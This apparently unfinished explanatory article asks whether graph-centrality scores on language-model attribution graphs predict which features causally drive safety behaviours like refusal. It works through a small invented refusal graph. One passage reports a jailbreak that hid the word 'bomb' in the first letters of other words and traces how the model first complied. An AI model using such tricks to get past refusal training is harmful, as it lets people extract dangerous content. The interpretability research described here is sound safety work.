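# Does graph centrality in attribution graphs track causal importance for safety behaviours?

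## What are attribution graphs, and why rank their nodes?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one output from one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity, and each arrow has a number showing how much one piece directly contributed to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes the version now in common use. Free software can now draw these graphs for many open models.

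The graphs can have thousands of nodes. Network science offers quick scores, called centrality measures, that estimate a node's importance from its position in the graph alone. Degree is the number of edges a node has. Betweenness is how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. Random-walk centrality, of which PageRank is the best-known version, is how often a walker who follows edges at random would visit the node. These scores would be very useful if the nodes that score highly were also the ones that matter when a model refuses a harmful request, deceives someone or pursues a goal. Whether they are has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what the nodes and edges are.

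### The parts of a language model

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum of the token's embedding and each layer's output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers affect one another. Attribution relies on being able to break the stream down at any depth into the contributions of everything that came before, which is possible because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it.

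Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much to take from each position up to the current one. It then copies a linear transformation of the information at those positions, weighted by the pattern, to the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from and what it moves are separable calculations.

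The other main component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works within a single position. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor nodes for a graph. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

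Hence features. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations, found by a sparse-coding method, that tends to stand for one recognisable thing. The method that matters most here is the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed as a stand-in for an MLP layer. It is much wider than the layer it imitates, but only a few of its units are active at once:

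$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and $z$ lists the features' activations. The training loss penalises both distance from the real MLP's output and total activation. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active it is on a given input, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to that activity. For one feature in the small model GPT-2, the tokens that contributed most to its activation were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it seems to represent Polish surnames. In a blind check of 50 random features from a larger model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41.

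Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This changes the shape of the graph. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's partner, ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at the first layer. Any score that counts edges or paths will therefore differ between the two graphs, even though the underlying model's computation was the same.

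### How to build the graph

The researcher first runs the model on the prompt, then replaces its MLPs with transcoder features. With this replacement alone, the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer test model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version at every layer and position. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (numbers that rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it) at their values from the original run. The result matches the original model's outputs exactly on that prompt.

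The graph has four kinds of node:

- features that are active on the prompt, each at a particular token position
- the embeddings of the prompt's tokens
- error nodes, which carry the part of the computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce
- output nodes, one for each likely next token

An edge from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

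Here the source's activation, $a_s$, multiplies a linear weight, $w_{s \to t}$. That weight sums over every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether straight along the residual stream or by way of attention heads. In the simplest case, two features from single-layer transcoders at the same position, the residual route contributes the dot product of the decoder vector and the encoder vector, which is the same for every prompt. Routes through attention heads also depend on the attention pattern, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

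If a source has activation 3 and its weight to the target is 0.5, the edge is 1.5. If the only other source contributes −0.4, the target's input is 1.1. In general the input to a feature, before its own threshold applies, is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

This sum is exact because the attention weights and normalisation denominators are frozen. An attention head's output is a sum of vectors, each multiplied by an attention weight. Normally both the vectors and the weights depend on the input, so their product is not linear, but fixing the weights makes the output linear in the vectors. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size, so fixing the denominator turns it into multiplication by a constant. The MLP's nonlinearity remains, in a sense, as the threshold inside each feature, but a direct edge ends just before that threshold. Effects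 that travel over two or more edges pass through thresholds, so the graph only approximates them.

Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph leaves out why a head attended where it did. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it did not show how the model had picked out 1945. The graph also omits features that another feature has suppressed, since only active features get a node. Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When the model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace where the refusal came from.

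When the method works, the result can be quite easy to follow. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas fed into features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers inhibited the Texas features in the real model and activated California features in their place, the answer became "Sacramento". They treat a graph as a source of hypotheses that need this sort of check, and estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

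The remaining difficulty is the graph's size. Roughly a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, typically to about a tenth of its nodes and a five-hundredth of its edges, which often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The choice of threshold is subjective. On one prompt about an acronym, a lenient setting kept 236 nodes and the default kept 55. Pruning itself ranks nodes by an influence score that adds up all the paths from a node to the output. Centrality computed on a pruned graph therefore ranks only the nodes that this earlier ranking kept.

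Other versions change the nodes or the endpoint. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, build graphs from raw MLP neurons, which removes transcoder errors, and recover a similar Dallas-to-Austin circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model. *ADAG* (2026), from the same team, groups such neurons and describes the groups automatically. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps the transcoder edge formula but traces back from a probe, a simple detector for a concept, instead of from an output token, as the standard graph does. This could be useful for behaviours that no single output token reveals.

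### Interventions, causal importance and safety behaviours

To find out whether a node matters, researchers change it and see what happens. Three kinds of intervention come up again and again:

- Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input.
- Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another.
- Steering scales a feature's activation, or adds to it, while the model runs.

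The causal importance of a node $v$ on a prompt $x$ is the resulting change in some measure $m$ of the model's behaviour:

$$I(v) = m\big(M(x;\, \mathrm{do}(v = v'))\big) - m\big(M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the model's ordinary run, and "do" means the experimenter forces $v$ to the value $v'$. A node's causal importance depends on which behaviour we study, how we measure that behaviour and what we do to the node.

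The same features can look incidental or essential to a refusal, depending on whether the intervention freezes the model's attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's training to refuse) that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. The model began to comply, then started a new sentence with "However" and refused. When they set the features for "new sentence" to zero and froze the attention patterns, the model mostly still refused, but without the "However". When they let the attention patterns change as well, it went on complying.

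The safety behaviours considered here are refusal, deception and goal pursuit. Refusal is declining a harmful request. Deception is giving someone a false impression that conflicts with what the model represents internally. Goal pursuit is producing outputs that work towards some outcome across varied situations, and it is worrying when the developers did not intend the goal. Refusal is the easiest of the three to study with attribution graphs. Claude 3.5 Haiku very often begins a refusal with "I", so Lindsey and colleagues could use that token as a proxy for the decision to refuse and trace back from it. Deception and goal pursuit tend to be spread over one or more whole responses, so a graph for a single token may capture only part of them.

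### Why rank the nodes at all?

Researchers rank nodes mostly because intervening on all of them takes a lot of compute. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer* that ablating each of $n$ active features in turn takes on the order of $n$ runs of the model. Their software's PyPI page lists a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes per graph. At that size, single ablations take 7,500 runs for one prompt, and testing every pair would take about 28 million. Trying several steering strengths multiplies the compute needed, as does having the model write a full answer each time, which may well be necessary to judge refusal or deception fairly.

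Building the graph also takes compute. One backward pass (the calculation that yields gradients) gives all the direct effects on one target node, so a full graph needs about one pass per active feature. That is the same order of compute as ablating each feature once. Once the graph exists, a centrality score takes only a little arithmetic on a matrix already in memory. Labelling a graph by hand is slow enough that *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models instead, and people can use a ranking to decide which nodes to look at first.

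Researchers already use scores in this way. Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for 200 harmful prompts and sorted the features by average influence to find those involved in refusal. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), which studies models that answer from retrieved documents, attaches degree and PageRank to every node as signs of its "local structural importance".

Such uses rest on what might be called the driver hypothesis, that central nodes drive the behaviour, so changing them changes it. Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *GraphGhost*. They merged attribution graphs across many reasoning problems, so that each node stood for a token at a given layer, and ranked the nodes by PageRank and by the number of incoming edges. Muting the ten nodes with the highest PageRank changed the models' answers more often than muting the next ten.

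But the top of their rankings is full of spaces, full stops and the word "the". This fits the rival traffic hypothesis, that a high score reflects how much passes through a node and has little to do with what the model ends up doing. When Dai and colleagues set everything at one layer to zero for the token "the", a model switched from English to Chinese halfway through an answer about body systems. That is a real causal effect, but it doesn't show that the model's reasoning about body systems happens there. An intervention can disrupt an answer without revealing how the model reached it. This one was also crude, because ablating a single feature would have removed only one of the contributions at that layer and token.

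A strong contribution in the graph does not guarantee an effect. In the Dallas circuit that Arora and colleagues traced, every neuron had passed a threshold for its contribution to the output. They sorted the most meaningful neurons into six groups and steered each group. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer, but steering the group for the concept "state" did not.

For safety behaviours, the two hypotheses differ on nodes that are active on every prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the ordinary human-assistant chat format directly activate features for declining to answer. Such format features could plausibly score highly in the graph of a refusal, and removing them might well disrupt the refusal. But they are also active on harmless requests, so they cannot explain why the model refuses one request and grants another.

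## How is each centrality measure computed on an attribution graph?

A small invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose a model is about to refuse a request. Its graph has two input tokens (e1 and e2), four features (H, P, R and S) and one output, the logit of a refusal token. H represents harmful requests, P represents the prompt's format, R promotes refusal and S suppresses it. All thresholds are zero, and there are no error nodes.

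```
e1 --(+6)--> H --(+4)--> R --(+7)--> refusal logit
e2 --(+6)--> P --(+3)--> R
             P --(+3)--> S --(-3)--> refusal logit
```

Each feature's activation is the sum of its incoming edges, so H and P have an activation of 6, R has 7 and S has 3. The logit is 7 − 3 = 4.

In a graph this small, we can ablate each feature and recompute the logit by hand. Without R, the logit falls by 7. Without H, R drops to 3 and the logit falls by 4, to zero. Without S, the logit rises by 3. Without P, R loses 3 but S also switches off, so the logit stays at 4. A centrality measure that tracked causal importance would rank R first, H second, S third and P last.

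### Degree and strength

Strength is the weighted counterpart of degree. It adds up the absolute weights of a node's edges instead of counting them:

$$\deg(v) = \sum_s \mathbf{1}[A_{s\to v}\neq 0] + \sum_t \mathbf{1}[A_{v\to t}\neq 0], \qquad \mathrm{str}(v)=\sum_s |A_{s\to v}| + \sum_t |A_{v\to t}|$$

In each formula, the first sum covers incoming edges (in-degree or in-strength) and the second covers outgoing edges. P has one incoming edge and two outgoing edges, and R has two incoming and one outgoing, so both have a degree of 3. H and S each have a degree of 2. R has the highest strength at 14, followed by P with 12, H with 10 and S with 6.

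Degree is not very informative before pruning because almost any two active features that the architecture allows to interact have a nonzero weight between them. A feature's degree therefore mostly reflects how many other features are active in earlier and later layers. Tiny edges add little to a feature's strength, but strength sums absolute weights, so contributions that cancel still increase it. For example, a feature with inputs of 50 and −49 has an in-strength of 99 but an activation of 1.

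Rescaling the weights can also make strength and degree more alike. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* represents each edge by the hyperbolic tangent of its weight, which puts every value between −1 and 1. Weights of 3 and 7 both become more than 0.99, so a strength computed from these rescaled values would be almost the same as the degree.

### Betweenness

Betweenness looks at every pair of other nodes and asks what fraction of the shortest paths between them run through $v$:

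$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. Paths must follow the arrows.

Suppose every edge has a length of 1. P lies on the only routes from e2 to R, to S and to the logit, so it scores 3. H lies on the only routes from e1 to R and to the logit, so it scores 2. The routes from e2 and P to the logit can go through R or S at equal length, so R and S each get half the credit for both routes. R also lies on the routes from e1 and H to the logit, so it scores 3, while S scores 1.

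These scores depend partly on pairs that don't include the output, such as e2 and S. If we count only paths that end at the logit, R still scores 3, while P, H and S each score 1.

We have to convert edge weights into distances before using them, because a strong edge should be short but the usual algorithms treat a larger number as a longer edge. If we used the absolute weights as distances, the route from P to the logit through S (3 + 3) would look shorter than the route through R (3 + 7), and S would score as much as R. Standard shortest-path methods also require that no distance is negative, so we can't use negative weights directly.

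One remedy is to use the reciprocal, $1/|A_{s\to t}|$, as the edge length. The route from P through R then has length 1/3 + 1/7, or about 0.48, compared with 0.67 through S. R's score rises to 4 and S's falls to zero.

Another conversion rule takes the negative logarithm of each edge's share of its target's total input. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying shares, so the shortest path is the one with the largest product of shares. P supplies 3/7 of R's input, and R supplies 7/10 of the logit's total absolute input, so the product for the path through R is 0.3. P supplies all of S's input, and S supplies 3/10 of the logit's, so the product for the path through S is also 0.3. The two paths tie, which gives the same scores as the unweighted calculation. S can therefore score 0, 1 or 2 on the same graph depending on the conversion rule, so a paper that reports weighted betweenness needs to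 state which rule it used.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, use degree and betweenness to identify "computational hubs". They build an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, then train a classifier on statistics of the graphs, including these two, to predict whether the step is correct. On arithmetic problems, the classifier rated a randomly chosen incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a correct one about 92% of the time, against 76% for the best of the methods they compared it with. The classifier only needs graphs of correct and incorrect steps to look different, so it would work just as well if the hubs had no part in causing the errors.

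### PageRank

PageRank imagines a walker who usually follows an edge and sometimes jumps to another node. A weighted version is

$$\phi_v = \gamma \sum_s \frac{|A_{s\to v}|}{\sum_t |A_{s\to t}|}\,\phi_s + (1-\gamma)\,\beta_v$$

With probability $\gamma$, often 0.85, the walker follows an outgoing edge, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. Otherwise it jumps, landing on node $v$ with probability $\beta_v$. In the original version, which Google used to rank web pages, the walker chooses uniformly among a page's links when following one and among all pages when jumping.

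Hoffmann, Budhathoki and Kleindessner (2024), in *LLM-Rank*, adapt the weighted version to decide which neurons to remove from a language model. They use absolute weights so that the calculation converges to positive scores, and they make jumps more likely to land on neurons with larger activations on sample text. A setting in their formula controls the mix between choosing edges by weight and choosing them with equal probability.

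The direction of the walk changes the features' ranking. In the worked graph, we set $\gamma = 0.85$ and make jumps equally likely to land on any node, including jumps from dead ends. If the walker follows the arrows, R scores 0.21, H and P score 0.11 each, and S scores just below them. The logit, where every path ends, scores highest. If we reverse the arrows, P scores 0.19, H 0.13, R 0.11 and S 0.09, so R drops from first to third among the four features.

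Dai and colleagues reverse only the edges that enter the output layer, so middle nodes receive score from both the inputs that activate them and the outputs they promote. On the worked graph, this would rank R first and S second, ahead of H and P. "PageRank on an attribution graph" can therefore refer to at least three different rankings.

### The influence score

The score that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning also comes from a random walk, but this one always starts at the output and never jumps. First, divide the absolute weight of each edge by the total absolute input of its target:

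$$M_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u\to t}|}$$

Each row of the matrix $M$ now sums to 1, apart from the rows of nodes with no inputs, which are all zeros. Let $w$ be a row vector that gives each output node its probability and every other node zero. The influence scores are

$$\pi = w\,(M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots) = w\,\big((I-M)^{-1} - I\big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. An entry $(M^k)_{ts}$ adds up all the paths of exactly $k$ edges from $s$ to $t$, with each path counted as the product of its shares. The whole series therefore adds up paths of every length.

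The same numbers describe a walk backwards through the graph. The walker starts at an output node chosen with the probabilities in $w$. From any node $t$, the walker steps to one of its sources, choosing $s$ with probability $M_{ts}$, and stops on reaching a node without inputs. The probability of being at node $v$ after $k$ steps is the corresponding entry of $wM^k$. Adding these probabilities over all $k$ gives the expected number of visits to $v$, which is the influence score. An attribution graph has no cycles, so the walker can visit a node at most once, and the score is also the probability of ever reaching it. (If the output probabilities in $w$ add up to less than 1, all the scores shrink by the same factor.)

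The series is finite because every step moves the walker to an earlier part of the computation, so no walk can be longer than the longest path in the graph. If that path has $L$ edges, $M^{L+1}$ and all higher powers are zero. Multiplying $I + M + \cdots + M^L$ by $I - M$ then gives $I$, so the short formula with the inverse $(I - M)^{-1}$ gives the same answer as the series.

On the worked graph the calculation takes three steps:

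1. From the logit, the walker goes to R with probability 0.7 and to S with probability 0.3.
2. From R, the walker goes to H with probability 4/7 and to P with probability 3/7. From S, the only way back is to P. This gives H 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 and P 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.
3. From H the walker reaches e1, and from P the walker reaches e2. The walk ends.

The influence scores are therefore R 0.7, P 0.6, H 0.4 and S 0.3. P ranks second because walks reach it by both routes. The calculation drops the minus sign on S's edge, so P's score adds its influence against refusal to its influence in favour of it, instead of subtracting it.

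Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero instead of taking their absolute values. R would then be the logit's only source and score 1, while H would score 0.57, P 0.43 and S 0. This reverses the order of H and P, but it leaves out S, a suppressor that does change the output.

In real graphs, backward walks can also end at error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues define the replacement score as the share of walks that end at the prompt's tokens. For a prompt about contacting patent examiners, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders, so most walks in the ordinary-transcoder graph ended at error nodes.

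We can also measure the flow through a group of nodes as the probability that a walk passes through at least one of them. For R and H, this is R's own score, 0.7, because a walk can reach H only through R. Adding the two scores would give 1.1, because walks that pass through both nodes would be counted twice.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, measured how much of the total flow from inputs to outputs went through features for a planned word. They used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The planning features' share of the flow tended to be larger when models correctly chose "an" than when they failed, but it was never large. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the flow went through features that call for an article and promote both "a" and "an". Yet setting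 the planning features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying their activations by five made them better, so features that carry little of the flow can still affect which output the model chooses.

### Signed path sums

To keep contributions that cancel apart from those that reinforce each other, we can retain the signs. For each path from a feature to the output, multiply the linear weights along it. Then add up the paths and multiply by the feature's activation:

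$$c_v = a_v \sum_{p:\,v\to \text{out}} \;\prod_{(s\to t)\in p} w_{s\to t}$$

These are the weights $w_{s\to t}$ without the source's activation, so the formula counts the activation only once. P has an activation of 6 and contributes 3 to R, which makes that weight ½. Its weight to S is also ½. R's weight to the logit is 1 and S's is −1. Hence

$$c_P = 6\left(\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times (-1)\right) = 0$$

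The same sum gives 7 for R, 4 for H and −3 for S. These match the ablation results exactly.

| Feature | Degree | Strength | Betweenness | PageRank, forwards | PageRank, backwards | Influence | Signed path sum | Change in logit when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 14 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.7 | 7 | −7 |
| H | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 4 | −4 |
| S | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.3 | −3 | +3 |
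| P | 3 | 12 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

A general result in *A control analysis perspective on Katz centrality* (Sharkey, 2017) explains the match. Katz centrality, an older relative of PageRank, scores a node by adding up all the paths that lead to it, with longer paths counting for less. A node that only receives can therefore score highly even though nothing else depends on it. Sharkey showed that the total effect of deleting a node is approximately its score as a receiver times its score as a sender. In one of his examples, this product was 230 for a node whose deletion had a true effect of 63.7, because the product counts paths that loop back through the node repeatedly. An acyclic graph has no such paths, so the product is exact. A signed path sum has the same form, since it multiplies a feature's activation, which is what the feature has received, by the sum over paths, which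 is what it passes on.

The match depends on every feature staying on the same side of its threshold. Suppose R needed an input of at least 5 to be active. Removing P would leave R with an input of 4, so R would switch off, and the logit would fall from 4 to 0. The signed path sum would still be zero. Real models may also have backup features that become active when another feature is missing, and the graph does not show them.

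P has zero net effect only while S is working. If we remove S first, the logit is 7, and removing P as well lowers it to 4.

A feature's signed path sum equals its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, with attention patterns and normalisation frozen. One backward pass gives this for every feature at once, so researchers don't need a graph to compute it. Signed sums also suit comparisons between two outputs. Subtracting the sum for a compliant token from the sum for a refusal token removes whatever a feature contributes equally to both, which isn't possible with unsigned influence.

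### Choices that change a ranking

Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by keeping the most influential nodes, up to about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. In the worked graph, R accounts for 35% of the four features' total influence, R and P together for 65%, and R, P and H together for 85%. The 80% rule therefore keeps R and P and drops H, even though removing H would eliminate the entire refusal logit.

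A 90% threshold drops only S. If we then recompute the influence scores, R has 1, H has 0.57 and P has 0.43, so H now ranks above P. P's signed path sum also changes from 0 to 3, because the path that cancelled its support for refusal is gone. Dropping one node matters much less in a graph with hundreds of nodes, but the threshold could still drop many small suppressors.

The cut-offs vary between papers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps 80% of the effect for nodes and 95% for edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops any edge whose absolute weight is below a fixed value, wherever it leads. On the worked graph, a fixed cut-off of 3.5 would remove both of P's outgoing edges and reduce its influence from 0.6 to zero. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for.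 On the acronym prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, it was 0.70 at the default threshold of 0.8 and 0.87 at the lenient threshold of 0.95. A ranking that holds at only one of these settings is weak evidence about the model.

**Merging similar features.** A transcoder may use several features for what a person sees as one concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature for saying "during" that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have more specific features. If a larger transcoder split H into two equal halves, the model's computation would stay the same, but each half would have an influence of 0.2, below S's 0.3, and R's degree would rise from 3 to 4.

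Researchers therefore often group related features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edge from a group $U$ to a group $V$ as

$$E_{U\to V} = \frac{\sum_{t\in V} f_t \sum_{s\in U} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t\in V} f_t}$$

where $A'_{ts}$ is the edge weight between two individual nodes and $f_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. The formula adds up contributions over the sources and averages them over the targets. Splitting a source into halves thus leaves the edge unchanged, and a group does not gain input simply by having more members.

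Merging can also hide opposing effects. Suppose P were two features, one feeding R and the other feeding S. Ablating the first would lower the logit by 3, and ablating the second would raise it by 3. Merged, they would have an influence of 0.6 but no net effect. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to affect later nodes in the same direction, which would keep these two features separate. They group features by hand because they found no automatic method that covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work.

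Groups that span several layers can also create cycles. If an early member of a group activates a feature outside it, which then activates a later member, the merged graph has a cycle. A backward walk can then visit the group more than once, so the influence score is no longer a probability.

Some methods merge nodes across positions instead. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, merges the error nodes at each layer across positions, and does the same with the input nodes. This accounts for most of the reduction in graph size. But a merged error node collects edges from many positions, so it could have a very high degree without corresponding to any single part of the model.

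**One prompt or many.** Dai and colleagues discard the weights when they build a graph for a single problem. For a dataset, they sum the weights across problems and then normalise them. Pooling this way favours nodes that appear often. Suppose that on harmless requests H is inactive, while P still sends 3 to R and 3 to S. R and S cancel, the refusal logit is zero, and every backward walk passes through P. Averaging the influence scores over nine harmless requests and one harmful one gives P 0.96, R 0.52, S 0.48 and H 0.04, even though H is the reason the model refuses the harmful request and not the others.

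Comparing harmful and harmless prompts works better here than averaging over many prompts, as it usually does for safety behaviours. The comparison shows which features go with refusal, rather than which ones the model uses often. Influence on the harmful request minus influence on a harmless one is +0.4 for H, +0.2 for R, −0.2 for S and −0.4 for P.

**Graphs built from weights alone.** A single graph for all prompts could be built from the weights between features, without any activations, but it would include interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, and so do the weights that connect them. Some of the resulting connections, the interference weights, are useless or harmful side effects of this compression. Avoiding them was the researchers'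 main reason for studying graphs of single prompts.

Interference weights can be large. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a one-layer model in which the strongest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. But size does not reliably identify interference, since a feature for Chinese text had large weights that were mostly useful. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the model's outputs raised its loss by only about 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of information), far less than removing the smallest weights did.

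Interference edges are a problem for centrality because they join features that are never active together. If we add a feature X to the worked example with a weight of 2 to R, but X is never active when R is, then X has no effect on R in a graph of a single prompt. In a graph of weights alone, however, its edge is three times as strong as H's, and 32% of backward walks would pass through X, compared with 11% through H.

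Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each weight by the source's average activation, counting only the cases in which the target is active too:

$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

The edge from X to R then becomes zero. The edge from any feature that completely suppresses its target also becomes zero, because the two are never active at the same time. A feature that reliably switched off refusal would lose its edge to the refusal feature, so a ranking based on such a graph could miss it.

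*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns which weights to keep by testing how they affect the model's loss. In a toy model, it separated useful weights from interference so well that the pruned model had a lower loss than the original. Doing the same for every pair of features in a large transcoder would be much harder, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

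## What kind of flow does each measure assume, and does a model match it?

The measures rank the same features differently partly because each formula assumes a different kind of flow. The social network researcher Stephen Borgatti made this argument in *Centrality and network flow* (2005). He treats a centrality score as an expected value for how often, or how soon, something moving through the network will reach a node if it moves the way the formula assumes. For any other kind of movement, the formula gives the "wrong" answer. Borgatti thought this was common because the most popular measures don't suit most of the flows that researchers care about.

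A centrality score can predict the effect of ablation only if it assumes the right kind of flow and the amount that flows through a node tracks what the network would lose without it. Traffic through a node can overstate its causal importance. For example, an airport's passenger count overstates how many journeys would fail if it closed, because some passengers could fly another way.

### Routes and methods of spread

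Borgatti sorts flows by the routes they take and by how they get from one node to the next. The possible routes are geodesics (shortest paths), paths, trails and walks. A walk can go anywhere the edges allow. *Consistency and differences between centrality measures across distinct classes of networks* (2018) defines a trail as a walk that can repeat nodes but not edges, and a path as a walk that can repeat neither. An attribution graph has no cycles, so every walk is also a trail and a path, and the only choice left is whether to count just the shortest paths or all of them.

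The methods of spread are transfer, serial replication and broadcast, and *Analyzing complex functional brain networks* (2013) gives an everyday example of each. A parcel moves by transfer, leaving one place for the next. A virus spreads by serial replication, passing to one person at a time while also staying with the person who had it. An email to a mailing list is a broadcast, which copies the message to everyone at once. The paper argues that neurons probably broadcast, although brain researchers often use betweenness, which assumes transfer.

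Betweenness assumes transfer because an item can take only one shortest path at a time, and its formula assumes equal traffic between every pair of nodes (Bockholt and Zweig, 2021, *A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality measures by empirical flow data*). Degree fits the first step of a broadcast because it counts the neighbours that would each get a copy.

PageRank follows walks, but researchers disagree about how it assumes flow spreads. *Centrality measure based on continuous-time quantum walks and experimental realization* (2017) groups it with broadcasts, while *Rethinking Centrality* (Ghosh and Lerman, 2012) treats it as dividing up a fixed amount. The formula supports the second view, because a node splits its score among its outgoing edges and each extra edge leaves less for the others.

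### Flows that divide and flows that copy

Ghosh and Lerman call a process conservative if the total amount in the network stays constant, and non-conservative if it can change. They illustrate this with people who pass money to their neighbours. Suppose someone with three neighbours receives 12 coins. In a conservative process, each neighbour gets 4 coins. In a non-conservative one, the person can mint money and give each neighbour 12 coins, or 36 in total.

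The scores that result from the two processes have similar formulas:

$$x_{\text{cons}} = (1-\alpha)\,s\,(I-\alpha D^{-1}A)^{-1}, \qquad x_{\text{non}} = s\,(I-\alpha A)^{-1}$$

Here $s$ lists the starting amounts, $A$ is the matrix of edges and $\alpha$ is the fraction that each node passes on at each step. The first formula is PageRank and the second is Alpha-centrality, a close relative of Katz centrality. Both inverses add up walks of every length. Apart from a constant, the formulas differ only by $D^{-1}$, which divides what a node sends out by its number of outgoing edges.

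In a network with cycles, copies can multiply forever, so alpha-centrality is defined only when $\alpha$ is below $1/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. Ghosh and Lerman note that this limit is also the epidemic threshold, the point above which a virus spreads to a large part of the network instead of dying out. An acyclic graph has no such limit because all its eigenvalues are zero, so we can set $\alpha$ to 1 and count every path at full weight, as the signed path sum does.

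Ghosh and Lerman tested whether matching the measure to the flow helps in practice, using data from Digg (a site where users voted for news stories) and Twitter. Both sites show a user's post to all of that user's followers, so a non-conservative measure should do better. Ghosh and Lerman compared the two centrality rankings with two measures of actual influence: how many followers passed on a user's posts, and how far the posts eventually spread.

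On Digg, Alpha-centrality predicted how far posts spread better than PageRank did. It also better predicted how many followers passed them on, except when $\alpha$ was above 0.85. On Twitter, PageRank better predicted the follower response when $\alpha$ was above 0.4, and both measures correlated negatively with how far posts spread. The Twitter sample had only 75 users, so those results are weak evidence. The measures also differed in their starting values as well as the type of flow they assume. Alpha-centrality started from each user's number of followers and PageRank started from equal amounts, which may have given Alpha-centrality an advantage in predicting follower response.

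### How much does a mismatch change the ranking?

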